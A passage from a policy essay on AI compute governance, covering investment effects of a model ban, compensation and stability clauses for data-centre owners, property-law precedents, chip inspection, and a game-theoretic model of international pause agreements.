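Nobody has measured the effect on investment, but indirect evidence suggests it was small. A forecast from before the order, cited by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, put this year's capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $700 billion, and the companies have since raised their plans to $720–740 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments in October at roughly $800 billion, though some contracts predate June.

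FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives one forecaster's estimates of what Anthropic would be worth three months after its stock-market listing. The central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. The pessimistic estimate, which the company's value had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, dropped from $750 billion to $627 billion after the ban and recovered to about $720 billion when the government lifted it. Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November.

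The effect was small partly because the order stopped two models but no chips, so Anthropic could use the chips for its other models. If the example data centre had stood idle for the same nineteen days in its first year, it would have lost about $0.9 billion of revenue, and its net present value would have fallen to about $4.0 billion.

The damage may come later. An industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to hesitate before committing to American AI. In Fortune (2026), the cloud analyst David Linthicum predicted a "chilling effect" on research. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government could take similar actions again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have to list such risks for investors, so the warning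 is weak evidence that Anthropic expects another order.

### Five ways to make a promise

| Device | What the owner gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for existing sites | The old rules continue for capacity built before a cutoff date | Favours today's largest owners |
| Compensation | Money if the regime closes a site that obeyed the rules | May encourage risky building |
| Stability clause | Fixed terms for a stated number of years | Can freeze a safety limit |
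| Review at fixed dates | No changes between reviews | Companies time their orders around the review |
| Trigger announced in advance | Knowledge of which event will change which rule | Misses dangers that nobody foresaw |

Exemptions cost the government nothing at first, but they can leave existing owners better off than they would be without the regime. If a levy on new sites slowed construction enough to raise rents by 5 per cent, an exempt site identical to the example data centre would gain about $2.6 billion over its life.

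Stability clauses are common in mining and oil contracts. Some freeze the law for one project, while others let the government change the law if it compensates the investor. The second kind suits AI better, if it covers only taxes, access prices and similar terms. A 10 per cent levy starting in the example data centre's third year would reduce its net present value by $1.9 billion, and a five-year clause would protect the owner from that loss. The clause should not cover limits on training, because nobody can promise that those limits will remain safe for five years.

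Fixed review dates reduce uncertainty for investors between reviews but concentrate it just before each one, when companies may delay investment until they know the result. If the new terms apply only to hardware ordered after the review, companies instead rush to order under the old terms. A regime could reduce both problems by reviewing a small part of the rules every year rather than all of them every five years.

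A regime can tighten its rules without breaking a promise if it announces in advance what would trigger the change. For example, it might say that a cap will fall by half if independent testers find that any model can perform a particular dangerous task. Investors can estimate how likely that is and account for it. But developers gain if testers find that their models can't perform the task, and no list of triggers will be complete. The dispute over Fable 5 began within days of its release.

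A regime therefore also needs an emergency power that lapses quickly. Under the thirty-day limit in MIRI's draft treaty, a full closure in the example data centre's first year would reduce its net present value by about $1.3 billion, which the project could survive. The regulator should have to publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details, and defend them in court. Investors could then see whether it was responding to evidence or punishing a company it disliked.

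### Whether compensation encourages reckless building

With a 5 per cent yearly risk of closure, the example data centre has a net present value of −$0.3 billion. If the regime promises to pay the undepreciated cost of any site it closes, the payment for this one would fall by $8 billion a year under straight-line depreciation. The table shows each year's chance of closure multiplied by the payment and then discounted, in billions of dollars.

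| Year of closure | Chance | Payment | Present value of expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 40 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 32 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 24 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 4.3% | 16 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 8 | 0.18 |
| Total | 22.6% | | 4.39 |

The promise raises the net present value to about +$4.0 billion, so the company builds. It also discourages the government from closing a site without a good reason.

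However, a company that expects full compensation has little reason to avoid projects that the regime will probably have to close. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed that landowners build too much if they expect full payment when the government takes their land. Similarly, if the example data centre is used in a way that raises its yearly closure risk to 20 per cent, the regime has a two-in-three chance of closing it within five years, but full compensation still makes it profitable.

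| Yearly closure risk | No compensation | Half the undepreciated cost | Full undepreciated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$0.3 billion | +$1.9 billion | +$4.0 billion |
| 20% | −$13.0 billion | −$5.6 billion | +$1.9 billion |

Paying half the cost keeps the ordinary project viable and stops the risky one. The right share depends on the project, but it should usually be well below 100 per cent. The regime should pay nothing to an owner who broke the rules or who built for frontier training above the announced limit.

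Even partial payments may make a government too reluctant to act. Closing the example data centre in its second year would cost $16 billion at the half rate. The regime can avoid most of this cost by ordering the owner to stop a dangerous use rather than close the site, since the chips can then earn rent from other customers. A safety regulator should also be able to stop the work at once, while a separate body settles the payment later.

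### What property law and investment treaties already require

American owners have some protection under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that this covers movable goods as well as land, so the government would have to pay for any chips it seized.

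When a rule only restricts how owners use their property, courts usually weigh the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court added that owners of movable commercial goods should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless. Most of a data centre's cost is computing hardware, so a ban on large training runs would probably require little or no compensation. Investors will have more protection than that only if the regime's rules explicitly provide it.

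Investment treaties protect only foreign owners, usually by requiring compensation for expropriation and forbidding unfair treatment. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), the arbitrators held that a non-discriminatory rule with a public purpose is not normally expropriation if the government followed due process. They made an exception for cases where the government had specifically promised the investor not to regulate. A stability clause therefore strengthens an investor's later claim, which is a good reason to keep safety limits out of the clause.

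Germany's nuclear policy shows what a reversal can cost. The government extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, then cut them short in 2011 after the Fukushima disaster. Germany's Constitutional Court largely upheld the closures in 2016 but required compensation for some of what owners had spent because of the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, and the Swedish owner Vattenfall dropped its treaty claim. The government was able to respond to a new fear, but the owners needed ten years of litigation to recover part of their losses. A payment formula agreed in advance would be much faster.

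### What inspectors can verify

Inspectors can check where chips are and who owns them more easily than what the chips are doing. A register could track each advanced chip from the manufacturer to its first and later buyers. Inspectors could then visit sites and compare serial numbers and power use with the register. Cloud providers' records would show how many chips each customer used and for how long. The counts have to be accurate, because a 5 per cent gap at the example data centre would be about 14,500 chips.

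Enforcing a cap on training runs requires records of how many chips worked together and for how long. Enforcing a cap on the share of compute used for research also requires judging what the compute was used for, so this cap is easier to evade.

Companies might also try to avoid inspection by spreading a training run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that this weakens detection that relies on spotting large data centres, and recommends chip tracking, broader registration rules, whistleblower protection and forensic accounting. Satellite images alone are therefore not enough, but a developer that hides its sites still has to buy chips, pay staff and keep them quiet.

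The cost of inspection is unlikely to stop a project. If inspection cost the example data centre $20 million a year, an invented figure, the project's net present value would fall by about $72 million, or 1.5 per cent. Owners will worry more about protecting their secrets. Bernabei and colleagues ask who the inspectors would be, why companies should trust them and how they would keep information secure. They suggest that monitoring built into chips should record only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and never collect the training data. They also expect companies to resist, citing Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspect's iPhone. Inspectors from rival countries would face even more suspicion.

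### Why growing computing power makes an agreement harder to keep

Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to pause capability research while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly resumes capability research, it needs twelve months rather than six to catch up, because it can no longer copy new advances from the leader.

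During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. Their capabilities stay the same, but a country that cheats later has more computing power and catches up faster. The leader's time to respond falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

Gan then calculates how much monitoring the agreement needs. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race openly. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme, the cheat gets only 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least:

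(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

The less time there is to respond, the more intensive the monitoring must be to reach 32 per cent. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

| Months since the pause began | Months left to respond to cheating | Cost of enough monitoring | Is the agreement worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
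| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months. That date moves a great deal when the assumptions change.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
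| Compute doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never worth starting |

These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself, although in Gan's main example the leader would still reach the most advanced stage first. If the payoffs instead use the model's 80 per cent chance of catastrophe when both countries race, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that a country would rather fall behind than respond, so its threat to restart does not deter the other country. Even with sufficient monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68 per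 cent of the time, which some governments would consider far too often.

The basic mechanism is more convincing than the dates. It creates a conflict for any regime that protects investment, because every new data centre for ordinary customers also adds chips that a government could secretly switch to research. Spending on inspection should therefore rise at least as fast as computing power, perhaps funded by a fee on each new chip. Countries should also agree in advance how they will respond to a breach, since each month of delay brings the end of the agreement about four months closer.

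### A checklist for judging a regime

Someone judging a proposed regime could start with these questions:

- Is a typical data centre for ordinary customers still worth building after all the levies, delays and access duties together?
- Do the strictest limits apply to capability research rather than to all computing power?
- Will taxes and access terms stay fixed for the life of one generation of chips?
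- Can the regulator stop a dangerous use within days, and does it then have to justify the decision in court?
- Do owners know before they build when they will receive compensation and how much?
- Can inspectors find missing chips while other countries still have time to respond?
- Do exemptions for existing owners end when their present chips wear out?

Once the regime is running, its designers need measures that could show if they were wrong. Total spending is a poor measure because cheaper chips can reduce it while capacity grows. It also doesn't distinguish a frontier training cluster from a data centre for hospitals. The measures below are more useful.

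| What to measure | Recent figure | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Combined share of the three largest cloud providers | 61% | Falls for several years, including after the shortage ends |
| TSMC's share of chip fabrication | 72.5% | Falls because a rival makes chips of similar quality |
| Nvidia's share of AI chip design | About 70% | Falls without a drop in total output |
| Cloud customers who change provider each year | No good public figure | Rises |
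| Capacity that serves customers | No good public figure | Keeps growing |
| Share of developers' compute used for capability research | No comparable public figures | Stays within the common limit |
| Public capacity for American researchers | About 5,000 H100 chips' worth | Grows faster than demand from funded projects |
| Time from approval to first operation in the United States | About 24 months | Does not lengthen |

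Market shares can be misleading. If the three largest cloud providers lose customers to a fourth company that they partly own, their dominance has not fallen. Lower rents are also ambiguous, since they can come from competition or from a collapse in demand.

If construction slows, the regime may not be the cause. Other causes leave different traces.

| Cause | What should happen to rents | Other evidence |
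|---|---|---|
| Chip shortage | Rise almost everywhere | Longer delivery times, even in countries outside the regime |
| Power shortage | Rise most where power is scarce | Chips in storage and longer queues for grid connections |
| Financial downturn | Fall if customers also cut spending | Higher borrowing costs, including for companies outside AI |
| The regime's rules | Rise for regulated capacity, unless a cap releases chips to customers | Fewer projects just above a threshold or inside member countries |

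Comparing similar countries inside and outside the regime helps to separate these causes, but projects that move between them can distort the result. For example, two groups of countries might each start 100 data centres a year. After one group joins the regime, it starts 80, while the other starts 90 because of a downturn. The difference of ten overstates the effect of the rules if four of the 90 projects moved from the regulated group. Without those moves, the downturn would have left each group with 86. The regulated group therefore has six fewer projects than expected, of which four moved and two were not started in either group.

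Researchers could make a similar comparison between projects just above and just below a threshold, or between countries that adopt the same rule a year apart. A regime should start collecting figures at least a year before it announces the rules, because companies will change their plans as soon as they hear the announcement.
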